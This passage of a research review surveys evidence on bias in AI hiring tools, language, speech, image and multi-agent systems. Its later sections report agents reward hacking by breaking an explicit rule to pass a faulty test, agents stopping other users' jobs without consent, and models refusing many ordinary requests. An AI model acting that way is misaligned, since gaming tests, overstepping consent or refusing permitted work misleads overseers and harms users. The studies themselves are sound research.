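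That is a small difference. Hoffstedde and colleagues had also used Claude to convert American résumés into Japanese ones, so the careers described were still largely American. This makes the study weaker evidence about hiring in Japan, but it does not undermine the comparison between men and women, because both had the same résumés.

The direction of bias can also depend on what the employer asks. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked seven models whether they would hire a candidate, how qualified the candidate was and how much they would pay. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and usually rated her as more qualified. But all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women lower pay on average.

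In the worst case, Mistral's salary offers to women in consulting were 89 cents for every dollar offered to men, though its gap across all industries was below 3 cents. The study grew out of a 2024 thesis, and its models, including LLaMA 2 and GPT-3.5, are now very old. It is mainly useful for showing that an audit of hiring decisions alone can miss a pay bias in the opposite direction.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six small models to rate how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate, and varied both the candidate and the job advertisement. Women averaged 7.53 out of 10 when the advertisement used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive", but 6.72 when it used words such as "competitive" and "decisive". Men's scores changed much less, from 7.11 to 6.85. Women therefore scored higher than men with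 the first style of advertisement and slightly lower with the second.

For race, the researchers compared advertisements that welcomed applicants from underrepresented groups with others that asked for "seamless cultural fit" and a polished style. The average scores were:

| Candidate | Inclusive wording | "Cultural fit" wording | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | 2.20 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | 1.97 |
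| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | 1.57 |
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | 1.00 |

The change in wording lowered the average for Black candidates the most, but white candidates had the lowest average with both kinds of advertisement. When the models played job-seekers and rated their own interest, the order did reverse between the two kinds. White personas were the least interested in the inclusive advertisements, and Black personas in the others.

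The prompts stated each candidate's race, which résumés seldom do, and larger models might respond differently. Still, a company could change which applicants its software favours just by rewriting a job advertisement. Kitahara and Yamaguchi also cite an audit of more than 360,000 résumés in which leading models gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women. Averaging the scores of all Black candidates would have hidden part of that difference.

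Some of these gaps could matter legally. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe a US rule of thumb under which a selection rate below four-fifths of another group's may indicate discrimination. In Karvonen and Marks's realistic tests, Mistral accepted about 40% of candidates. With a gap of 11 points, it would have accepted roughly 45% of Black candidates and 34% of white ones. The white rate would then be about three-quarters of the Black rate, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

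### Telling a model to be fair

Adding an instruction to the prompt is the easiest remedy for bias. Hoffstedde and colleagues told their models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely, but the advantage for women fell only from 0.16 points to 0.14, a change too small to distinguish from chance. They tried only one wording, so another might have worked better.

Sivakumar and colleagues compared several kinds of prompt. The most successful kind first replaced the sensitive words with neutral placeholders, then asked again with the original words. This reduced the smaller Llama model's average bias from about 27% to 6%, but in Falcon and Mistral the correlation between intrinsic and extrinsic bias stayed above 0.9. Starting the prompt with opposite stereotypes, such as a statement that all flutists are men and all drummers are women, reversed the pattern of bias in three models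 but not in Falcon.

Employers can instead remove the names. When Hoffstedde and colleagues did so, nearly all of the women's advantage disappeared. This was bound to happen, because the male and female versions differed only in the name. Real résumés contain other clues to gender and race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college or a mostly white one. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, though they might also have been responding to differences between the colleges other than race.

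Hiding names can also cause practical problems. GPT-4o refused 42% of Hoffstedde and colleagues' requests in which a privacy filter had replaced the name with a placeholder.

### Editing what the model represents

Karvonen and Marks had more success with a change inside the model. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Some of the information in them concerns the race and gender of the people in the text. The method finds that information and makes it the same for everyone:

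1. The researchers give the model short invented scenarios about people of different races and genders, and record its activations.
2. They average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. After adjusting for how much each number normally varies, this gives a direction, **u**, along which the two groups differ.
3. They calculate the midpoint, *b*, between the two groups' averages along that direction.
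4. When the model reads a real résumé, they move each activation to the midpoint.

For a single characteristic, the last step is

**v**′ = **v** − (⟨**v**, **u**⟩ − *b*) **u**

where **v** is the original activation, **v**′ is the edited one, and ⟨**v**, **u**⟩ is the original's position along the direction **u**. Suppose that white candidates average 1 on this scale and Black candidates average 3. The midpoint is 2, so a résumé at 3.4 moves to 2, and so does a résumé at 0.8. The model keeps whatever it has worked out about experience and skills, as long as that information lies in other directions. Karvonen and Marks made the edit for race and gender together, in every layer and at every word or part of a word.

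Moving activations to the midpoint worked better than setting them to zero, which had stopped some Gemma models from giving valid answers. The midpoint edit usually reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than 1 percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

The researchers derived the directions from names, pronouns and explicit statements of identity in scenarios about a paragraph long, written by another language model. The directions still worked on real résumés, with different companies and different forms of answer, and when the only clue was a college. Different clues therefore seem to lead to much the same representation of race inside the model, and editing that representation counters the effect of all of them at once. The effect of an anti-bias instruction, by contrast, depends on the rest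 of the prompt.

The gap almost disappeared when the researchers edited only the models' representation of race and gender, so this representation must have helped cause the gap. Correlations like those of Sivakumar and colleagues cannot establish causation.

Gonen and Goldberg found that a similar method mostly hid gender bias in word embeddings instead of removing it, which is a reason for caution. Karvonen and Marks partly address this concern, because they measured the models' decisions as well as changing their representations. But information about race could remain in other directions in the representations and affect decisions that nobody tested.

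The edit may also have changed more than the bias. In the realistic tests, it raised the share of candidates that one Gemma model accepted from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. But closing even a 12-point gap entirely by accepting more of the disfavoured group would explain only about 6 points of that 13.5-point rise.

An employer could use the edit for hiring and turn it off for tasks that need the information it removes. However, the edit requires access to the model's internal workings, so Karvonen and Marks tried it only on the downloadable models. An employer who rents GPT-4o or Claude over the internet would have to ask the developer to make the edit.

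### What a forecast from Amazon's case would have got right

Amazon's program marked women down. Someone who predicted in 2018 that general-purpose models would show the same kind of harm, treating male and female applicants differently, would have been right. But in most of the hiring tests, the models did not mark women down.

The direction of bias also varies among current tools. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an audit in which software that matches résumés to jobs using embeddings favoured white-sounding names in 85% of comparisons.

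It is unclear whether the cause carried over. Amazon's program learned from a history of hiring mostly men, and language models also learn from text that reflects past inequality. Hoffstedde and colleagues mention a proposed explanation for the reversal, that developers overcorrect when they use human feedback to make models less biased against women. Consistent with this, the two most recent Western commercial models in their study showed a stronger preference for women than DeepSeek or Llama. But the companies' models differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested the explanation by changing only that part of the training.

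The standard test for hiring bias, which compares identical résumés under different names, still exposes bias in general-purpose models, but its simple version missed gaps that appeared once the prompt described a real employer. Anti-bias instructions that had worked in the simple version then failed. The gaps often favored women, so an employer who assumed the old bias remained and gave women extra points to offset it would often have widened the gap.

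## Whether bias shrinks as models become more capable

Amazon's résumé screener marked women down and most of the later language models marked them up, so comparing them does not show whether bias fades as AI improves. One reason to expect it to fade is that bias often looks like a mistake. A face classifier that labels a woman as a man is wrong, and a better classifier will be wrong less often. But language models learn by predicting what people write, which includes a lot of prejudice, so a model that predicts better may also copy that prejudice more exactly.

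Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) present arguments on both sides in *Safetywashing*. One is that bias shrinks because a more capable model has a better grasp of what racism is, so a developer can simply instruct it not to be racist. The other is that a model closely imitates the biases in its data. Ren and colleagues think arguments like these are unreliable until someone measures what happens.

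### Errors and accurate inferences

Some harms are errors, such as a mistaken identification or an invented criminal record, and greater accuracy reduces them. But more accurate predictions of cost would not have reduced the harm done by the health-care score. A model can also misuse a correct inference. For example, it might correctly infer from a caller's voice that she is a woman, and for that reason describe her as a legal assistant instead of a lawyer.

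Stereotypes are harder to classify. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021), who introduced the BBQ bias test, point out that some stereotypes match real differences between groups. Older people, for example, are more likely to have trouble hearing. It is still a mistake to conclude from age alone that the older of two strangers is the one who misheard. But someone who had to guess would be right more often by choosing the older one, so a model that has to guess may rely on such stereotypes more as it learns more about the world.

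### How far errors have fallen

On easy tasks, the best models now make few errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four that differ only in details. Each model attempted every question six times, and Kelly and colleagues used these attempts to calculate how it would do if it tried each question in a family four times, or 16 attempts in all. The table shows the results for five of the models.

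| Model | Right on a single try | At least one of 16 attempts right | All 16 attempts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The last column exaggerates small differences, as all-or-nothing scoring did in the dispute over emergent abilities, but it is the relevant one for anyone who needs the model to be right every time. It also helps show whether mistakes are random or consistent. If GPT-6.2 Astra's failures were random, it would get all 16 attempts right in only about 70% of families. It managed 92.4% because it failed nearly every time on a few questions and hardly ever on the rest. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got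 wrong. A face-recognition program with consistent errors would keep misidentifying the same people, rather than inconveniencing everyone now and then as random errors would.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture, and extra reasoning did little to prevent these errors. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score for getting all 16 right fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following questions, but by only 3.1 points on visual ones. Harms from misreading images may therefore decline more slowly than harms from faulty calculation. People and models also tended to find opposite kinds of questions difficult, so a manager cannot predict a model's mistakes from what she finds hard.

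Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already failed, so these error rates overstate how often the models err in everyday use. The exam also does not compare accuracy across groups of people, so it does not show whom the remaining errors affect. Suppose a face classifier errs on 30% of one group and 10% of another, and its successor errs on 3% and 1%. The gap has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 2, but the first group is still misclassified three times as often. If people also use the successor ten times as much, it makes as many mistakes as before.

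In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or gave the usual solution to a well-known puzzle even though a crucial detail had changed. A stereotype can mislead similarly, by suggesting an answer that the text does not support.

### How BBQ works

BBQ tests for bias directly. In one of its questions, a girl and a boy stay behind after their first maths class to talk to the teacher, and the model has to say who is bad at maths. In this ambiguous form, the right answer is that nobody can tell. The unambiguous form adds that the boy found the class too easy and asked to move up, while the girl was scared of failing, so the right answer is the girl. In other versions the children swap roles, so that the right answer goes against the stereotype.

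Parrish and colleagues ask models both who is bad at maths and who is good at it. A model that answers "the girl" to both questions just tends to pick girls, but one that answers "the girl" to the first and "the boy" to the second is following the stereotype. They wrote 325 templates like this one, about age, religion, race and other characteristics, and filled them in to make 58,492 questions.

For the ambiguous questions, the bias score is

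*s* = (1 − *a*) × (2*b* − 1)

where *a* is the share of questions to which the model correctly answers "unknown", and *b* is the share of its other answers that follow the stereotype. Zero means no consistent bias and 1 means that every answer is stereotyped. Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 60 of 100 questions and follows the stereotype in 30 of the other 40. Its score is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. A second model answers "unknown" to 90 questions and follows the stereotype in all of the other ten, so its score is 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. The second model gives far fewer stereotyped answers, but whenever it does guess, it guesses according to the stereotype.

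In 2021, Parrish and colleagues found that when models answered ambiguous questions wrongly, the more capable ones followed stereotypes more often. The share of wrong answers that matched the stereotype ranged from 56% for the smallest version of RoBERTa to about 77% for UnifiedQA, the strongest model tested.

### Opposite trends in one benchmark

Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 with 26 chat models. They combined twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score and checked whether the models ranked in the same order on tests of bias. A correlation of 100% would mean exactly the same order. They recoded the results so that a higher score always meant a safer model, so a positive correlation means that more capable models showed less bias.

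| Test of bias | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| BBQ, unambiguous questions | 76.8% |
| Winogender (working out whom a pronoun refers to) | 75.6% |
| Discrim-Eval (decisions such as approving a loan) | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs (stereotyped sentences) | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% |

The two forms of BBQ cover the same groups and stereotypes, but their correlations have opposite signs. In the unambiguous form, the answer is in the text, so a model that reads well gets it right whatever associations it has learned about girls and maths. In the ambiguous form, better reading helps only if the model detects that the information is missing and answers that it is missing. Desai and colleagues later found that BBQ accuracy tracks reasoning scores, which fits this explanation.

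Parrish and colleagues included the unambiguous questions mainly to contrast with the ambiguous ones. Ren and colleagues complain that developers, including Google DeepMind, have nonetheless presented better scores on the unambiguous questions as progress in safety. They call this safetywashing, or passing off a gain in general ability as a gain in safety.

The correlation of −37.3% is good evidence that bias on ambiguous questions was not shrinking as these models became more capable, but poor evidence that it was growing. Ren and colleagues treat any correlation below 40% as low, and with only 26 models this one falls just short of statistical significance. They found a clearer decline in another behaviour, with more capable models more likely to repeat a user's own opinion back to them (−66.8%). The same models were much better at recognising what is ethical (82.2%), so a model can evidently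 improve at identifying good behaviour without behaving better.

### Fewer biased answers or fewer answers

A model can also lower its bias score just by answering less often. Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026), in *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, tested three families of small models on BBQ. Larger models were far more accurate, but bias followed no simple trend. Accuracy rose from 49% with 0.6 billion parameters to 89% with 8 billion in the Qwen3 family, and from 39% with 1 billion to 92% with 12 billion in Gemma 3.

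Paxton and colleagues also compressed the models by storing their numbers less precisely, as companies do to run them on phones. Of 50 compressed versions, 26 gave fewer biased answers than the original, but 20 of those 26 also said "unknown" more often when the text contained the answer. The most extreme version would have looked much fairer to an auditor who counted only biased answers, which fell by 15 percentage points, but its unjustified "unknown" answers rose by 16 points.

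A stronger model can guess more often than the one it replaces. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. If a model also guessed more often about people, its bias score on ambiguous questions would get worse even if its stereotypes stayed the same.

### The method of testing changes the trend

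Researchers have reached contradictory conclusions about model size and bias partly because they test for bias in different ways. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, rewrote existing tests in two forms. In one, the model judges one person at a time, such as whether a school should hire Mary as a maths teacher, and in the other it has to choose between Mary and James. Neither form contains enough information to decide.

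Among 12 models of different sizes, larger models showed stronger gender preferences on three of five tests when they had to choose between people, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.82. The correlations on the other two tests, one of which was BBQ, were not significant. When the models judged people one at a time, only one of the five correlations was significant. Whether bias appears to increase with model size therefore depends partly on whether the models compare people or judge them individually.

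However, some of that growth may not be prejudice. In two of the three tests, the models in effect picked the more unusual of two statements, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. A model that better captures what people commonly say will pick the second more reliably, whether or not it would treat anyone unfairly. In the third test, which offered people advantages, the models tended to favour women, as many did in the hiring experiments, so the stronger preferences of larger models were not always the traditional ones.

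Asking the models to reason step by step also strengthened their preferences in comparisons. On a scale where 0 is even-handed and 1 is a complete preference, one 120-billion-parameter model went from 0.00 to 0.65 on one test and from 0.00 to 0.77 on another. Most models that said they were choosing at random still tended to choose the same person after the researchers swapped the order of the options.

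Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, found the opposite effect in some models. They adapted a psychological test of unspoken associations. The model receives a shuffled list of words about careers and families and attaches a name, such as Ben or Julia, to each. A score of 1 means that it gave every career word to Ben and every family word to Julia, and 0 means an even mixture. The averages for 15 stereotypes were:

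| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Apsel and Jones then tried words that are neutral in themselves but usually appear alongside positive or negative ones, such as "restore" (peace) and "cause" (damage). Reasoning did not weaken these associations in the same way, so it does not suppress learned associations in general. A likely explanation is that reasoning lets some models recognize a stereotype and apply their training about it. The differences between companies fit that explanation, although the GPT row compares GPT-4.1 with o3, and these models differ in more than reasoning.

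The two studies may disagree because they allow different responses. A model that detects the stereotype in a list of words can divide the names evenly, but it doesn't have that option when it must choose either Mary or James. The studies also used mostly different models. Marcuzzi and colleagues used a prompt to switch on reasoning, while Apsel and Jones did so only for the Llama family, where they found no benefit.

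### What a model can tell about its user

Greater ability can create new opportunities for bias. In *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that process speech directly, using 1,370 recordings of men and women saying the same everyday sentences. The models chose which of two terms, such as "lawyer" or "legal assistant", described the speaker.

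Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the speaker's gender correctly 99% of the time and showed the strongest stereotyping. Llama-Omni and Voxtral, which were right 36% and 53.5% of the time, showed no significant stereotyping. This is almost inevitable, because a model that cannot tell women's voices from men's cannot treat them differently. As models get better at understanding speech, they lose this accidental protection against bias. Holtermann and colleagues note that models score higher on standard audio tests if they recognise gender, so developers have a reason to improve this ability.

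They also gave the models the same sentences as text, with a man's or a woman's name attached. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stereotyping was much weaker with text. The odds of a stereotyped choice of profession were about 1.3 times what they would have been without bias, compared with 1.9 times for voices. A company that had tested only the text version would have underestimated the bias in the spoken one.

Photographs can have a similar effect. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, attached a photo of the supposed user to requests unrelated to the user's appearance. They chose this method because many models now refuse direct questions about the people in pictures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81% to 100% of the prompts in four older tests, leaving too few answers to measure.

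All 20 models in the study responded differently to different users, and the differences were larger in more open-ended tasks. On a scale from 0 to 100, bias averaged 27.2 when the models wrote a story about an imaginary person, 4.7 when they explained a technical term and 1.5 when they answered exam questions. Men more often received stories about mechanics, and women more often received stories about nurses. The three scores measure differences in characters' traits, in the difficulty of explanations and in accuracy, so they are not strictly comparable.

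More capable models were much less biased on the exam questions, with correlations between capability and bias of −0.81 for gender and −0.84 for race. The relation was weak in stories and explanations. This must be partly because bias on the exam is a gap in accuracy, and a model that gets nearly everything right for everyone has little room for a gap. A story has no right answer, so nothing similar limits how much it can vary with the user's sex. Hirota and colleagues left three models out of the exam results because their answers were close to random. Of the other 17, GPT-5 had the lowest bias on the exam (0.5 for gender and 0.4 for race), but its bias scores on stories were 14.5 and 16.8.

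### Newer versions of the same model

Researchers can also look for a trend by comparing successive versions of a product. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used four versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations, with prompts that didn't mention gender. They then used software to classify the people as men or women.

| Version | Average distance from an even split | Pictures showing men | Shortfall of women compared with the US workforce |
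|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 28.9 points | 77.0% | 27.1 points |
| 2.1 | 31.5 points | 77.3% | 27.6 points |
| XL | 32.5 points | 81.0% | 31.2 points |
| 3 Medium | 29.1 points | 70.1% | 20.4 points |

The title is based mainly on the first column, where the newest version is no better than the oldest. That measure would also count a realistic set of pictures as biased, because 87% of American nurses are women, which is 37 points away from an even split. The newest version is the best of the four by the other two measures, although the two versions before it did not improve on the oldest. It also got worse in some respects, showing men in 98% of its pictures of pilots.

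These pictures are inaccurate as well as stereotyped. Women make up 48% of American scientists but between 1% and 18% of the scientists in the pictures generated by the four versions. A model can accurately reproduce patterns in its training images and still misrepresent the world, so a learned bias can also be an error.

Le Beux, Audu and colleagues (2025), in *AfriStereo*, found no decline in bias from older to newer small language models. They collected 1,163 stereotypes from 107 volunteers in Nigeria, Kenya and Senegal, and measured how often a model gave the stereotyped sentence a higher probability than its opposite. The four older general-purpose models, from 2019 to 2022, did so in 63% to 71% of cases, and five from 2023 and 2024 did so in 70% to 78%. But some of the opposites, such as "Women are uncaring", are also less natural English, so a model that predicts English better might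 give the stereotype a higher probability for that reason alone.

There is less evidence about the largest commercial models. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.8 generally matches or outperforms Opus 4.7 on safety tests that include bias, and its report on Claude Sonnet 5 describes results similar to those of earlier models. These are a company's broad judgements of its own products, and they suggest slow progress at most.

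### Projecting beyond present models

Forecasts about bias are most reliable for tasks that have a right answer. If models keep becoming more accurate, differences in accuracy between groups will eventually have to shrink, as they have on exam questions. We can reasonably expect that an advanced general system will very rarely misread a clear statement about a girl and a boy. Visual mistakes will probably take longer to disappear, and a system with a small average error rate could still fail consistently for one group.

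There is no comparable reason to expect stereotyped guesses to disappear, because accuracy does not determine what a model does when it has too little evidence. The studies do not support predicting that these guesses will increase, either. The models differ in their data and later training as well as in ability, so any trend in their scores partly reflects developers' decisions. Hirota and colleagues found that commercial models were less biased than open ones, and that neither size nor performance explained the difference. They suggest that continuous monitoring by the companies may be responsible. If so, the bias of future models depends on whether companies continue that monitoring.

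Models will very likely become better at inferring who someone is from a voice, a face or a few paragraphs of writing. It is much less certain whether they will use those inferences unfairly. GPT-4o Audio consistently declined to state a speaker's gender, so developers can keep a model from stating it, but the speaker's gender may still influence how the model behaves.

A firmer forecast would require testing models that differ only in size or ability. The tests would need to include ambiguous comparisons and open-ended tasks as well as questions with a right answer. Paxton and colleagues came fairly close by comparing models of different sizes from the same family, but their largest model had 12 billion parameters.

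## Whether findings about single answers hold for agents and linked systems

Most tests of bias score one output at a time. A model rates a résumé or answers a question from the BBQ benchmark, and the researcher records the result and starts afresh. Banks use loan-scoring software in much the same way. But an agent that runs a hiring round might search for candidates, read their profiles, write to some of them and rank those who reply. Several agents may share the work, and thousands of employers may rely on the same model.

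A small bias can grow over many steps. Suppose an agent screens candidates in five steps, and each step on its own would keep 95% of the qualified candidates in group A and 90% of those in group B. A test of any single step would find a gap of 5 points. If the losses at each step are independent, the agent ends up with 77% of group A and 59% of group B, a gap of 18 points. If every step would reject the same people, the later steps remove nobody new and the gap stays at 5 points.

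Fairness researchers were thinking about such systems before they were in wide use. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treated agency as a matter of degree that depends on four characteristics:

- underspecification, when an operator sets a goal without saying how to reach it;
- directness of impact, when actions take effect without a person in between;
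- goal-directedness, when the system behaves as if it were pursuing a measurable objective;
- long-term planning, when its decisions depend on one another over a long period.

An agent can choose and read the papers for a literature review, whereas a search engine leaves both tasks to its user. Chan and colleagues saw their work as continuing research on automated decisions, which had already documented harms that build up slowly. They cited a rent-setting algorithm that may have contributed to higher rents across the United States, although no single price would necessarily have looked alarming. They also expected harms that nobody had yet identified, partly because agents can pursue goals their designers did not intend. They based these forecasts on mechanisms and incentives, with little data on agents themselves.

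### From answers to decisions

In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested whether bias grows as models become more agent-like. They suspected that a model could answer questions about social groups fairly and still make biased decisions, a problem they call masking. Their benchmark covers job applications, loans and medical triage. Each invented profile appears under six kinds of name, which suggest a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Depending on the condition, the model decides at once, reasons step by step, imagines a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or can ask for more information.

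Across 7,909 decisions by three Claude models and a small version of Llama 3.1, bias did not rise steadily from the simplest condition to the most agent-like. The groups' scores differed by more than chance would explain in 4 of the 34 combinations of model, task and condition, and all 4 were in hiring. White men's names had the lowest average score in each of these, but the gap between the highest and lowest groups was only 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. In one of them, Claude Sonnet advanced 50% of applications with white men's names and 65% of those with Black women's names, a ratio below the four-fifths threshold.

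An earlier draft reported substantial bias because of a statistical mistake. It compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two runs of the same request, but six random numbers usually spread further apart than two. If scores vary only by chance and are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, two of them differ by 1.13σ on average, while the highest and lowest of six differ by 2.53σ. Chance alone therefore gives a ratio of about 2.25, close to the draft's 2.4.

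Despite its name, the benchmark does not test agents. Each condition is a single request with a different instruction, and a model that asks for more information receives none. Morla and colleagues also recorded only decisions and scores, so they could not directly compare what a model says about a group with how it treats that group. Their results suggest that asking a model to deliberate does not greatly increase its bias, but they are not evidence about an agent that works unsupervised for hours.

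### When discussion changes bias

Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, studied real exchanges between models. Groups of three models discussed each case for up to five rounds, nearly always until they agreed. They predicted which of 488 people earned more than $50,000 a year and which of 763 German bank customers were credit risks. The researchers tested 20 groups drawn from ten models, using two discussion formats. The table shows the gap in accuracy between predictions for men and for women, in percentage points, for three groups on the income task.

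| Members | Each member alone | After discussion, in each format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3, 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2, 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0, 9.9 |

The first group was more biased than any of its members, and the second was less biased than any of its own. Across all the groups, discussion usually reduced bias a little. The median change was a 3% reduction in the accuracy gap for incomes and an 8% reduction for credit. But in the worst 5% of comparisons the gap grew by at least 38% for incomes and 45% for credit, and in the worst 1% it more than doubled. On some other measures, bias increased up to tenfold.

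Madigan and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can predict a group's bias from its members is too strong for the three groups in the table, where a guess of 11 points would have been within about 3 points every time. The largest proportional increases can also start from a gap close to zero. With 488 people, changing five predictions for the sex with fewer people is enough to move the accuracy gap by two points. Models working alone were also told not to give reasons, while models in a discussion were told to give them, so the comparison changed two things at once.

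Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied systems of agents that predicted whether students would fail a course. They covertly instructed some agents to favour one sex in borderline cases. To measure the effect, they added the drop in the favoured sex's predicted failure rate to the rise in the other's.

In the simplest system, a single agent made the prediction. In the largest, one agent described patterns in the data, another made a prediction, and a conventional machine-learning program made its own. A third agent acted as judge when the two predictions differed. The table shows the effect of favouring women among 395 mathematics students. A value of 0.10 means a total shift of 10 percentage points.

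| Model | Lone agent | Large system, agents biased one at a time (sum of three effects) | Large system, all three agents biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.088 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.171 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.387 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.290 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 0.296 | 0.194 | 0.143 |

Wu and colleagues emphasise Gemini, where biasing all three agents together had almost twice the combined effect of biasing each one separately. They describe similar patterns in other models, but their figures do not support this. For GPT-5.4, the effect of biasing all three exceeded the sum of the separate effects by less than the margin of error, and for the other three models it was well below the sum. In four of the five models, the large system with every agent biased was less biased than a single agent given the same instruction.

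The conventional program probably explains much of this. In a smaller system without the program or the judge, biasing only the predicting agent had a much larger effect, and adding both reduced that effect by 74% on average. When all the agents were biased, they disagreed with the program more often, so a biased judge settled more cases. A test of the lone agent would have correctly identified Gemini as the most easily biased, but it would have overestimated the effect in the large system by a factor of about 2 to 3.5 for Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen.

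### Faults that arise between agents

Three studies from the autumn of 2026 look at faults other than bias. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

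Each team had a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the lone agent's. The shortfall was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest shortfall, at 3 points, and the other models had shortfalls of 12 to 17. A model's behavior alone, even together with its teams' results on one task, would not have been enough to predict its teams' results on the other.

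Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility. Each coder kept to its own part of the program. Teams tested the finished program less often than lone agents did, and were less likely to try to fix the harm when they noticed it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap on sepsis, but explained much less of the news results. Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead who could change any part of the program.

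In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that serve different people. In one of their four settings, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent acting for everyone achieved 64% of the best possible value, compared with 30% for separate agents that could message one another. In another setting, agents arranged a group meal or a shared booking for which one person had made a particular request. Someone had nearly always sent that request to the agent that placed the order, but the agent had it in view when ordering in only 47% to 67% of cases.

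The researchers chose requests that current models can handle individually, so a test of one agent with one user would have missed most of these failures. But separate agents don't necessarily do worse than a single agent. At a simulated clinic, better instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single agent without those instructions.

The shared budget also shows how an allocative harm could arise without prejudice. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per trial on average, but Opus 5 agents never did. If people brought different agents to the same budget, each person's share might depend on whose agent was most aggressive. Paliskara and colleagues did not test mixed teams. A test that only swaps names on applications would not reveal the problem.

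Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave 20,111 agents programming problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. In one of the 17 experiments, 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the others, but on a second problem no agents in the networks cheated.

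Cheating still spread among the agents when it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the team's records also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected. One warning cut that number to 12, and a second cut it to 2.

An ordinary test of a lone agent would have badly underestimated the problem, but a slightly different test would have exposed part of it. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Testing agents alone would have been a good guide for one model, Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

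### One model behind many decisions

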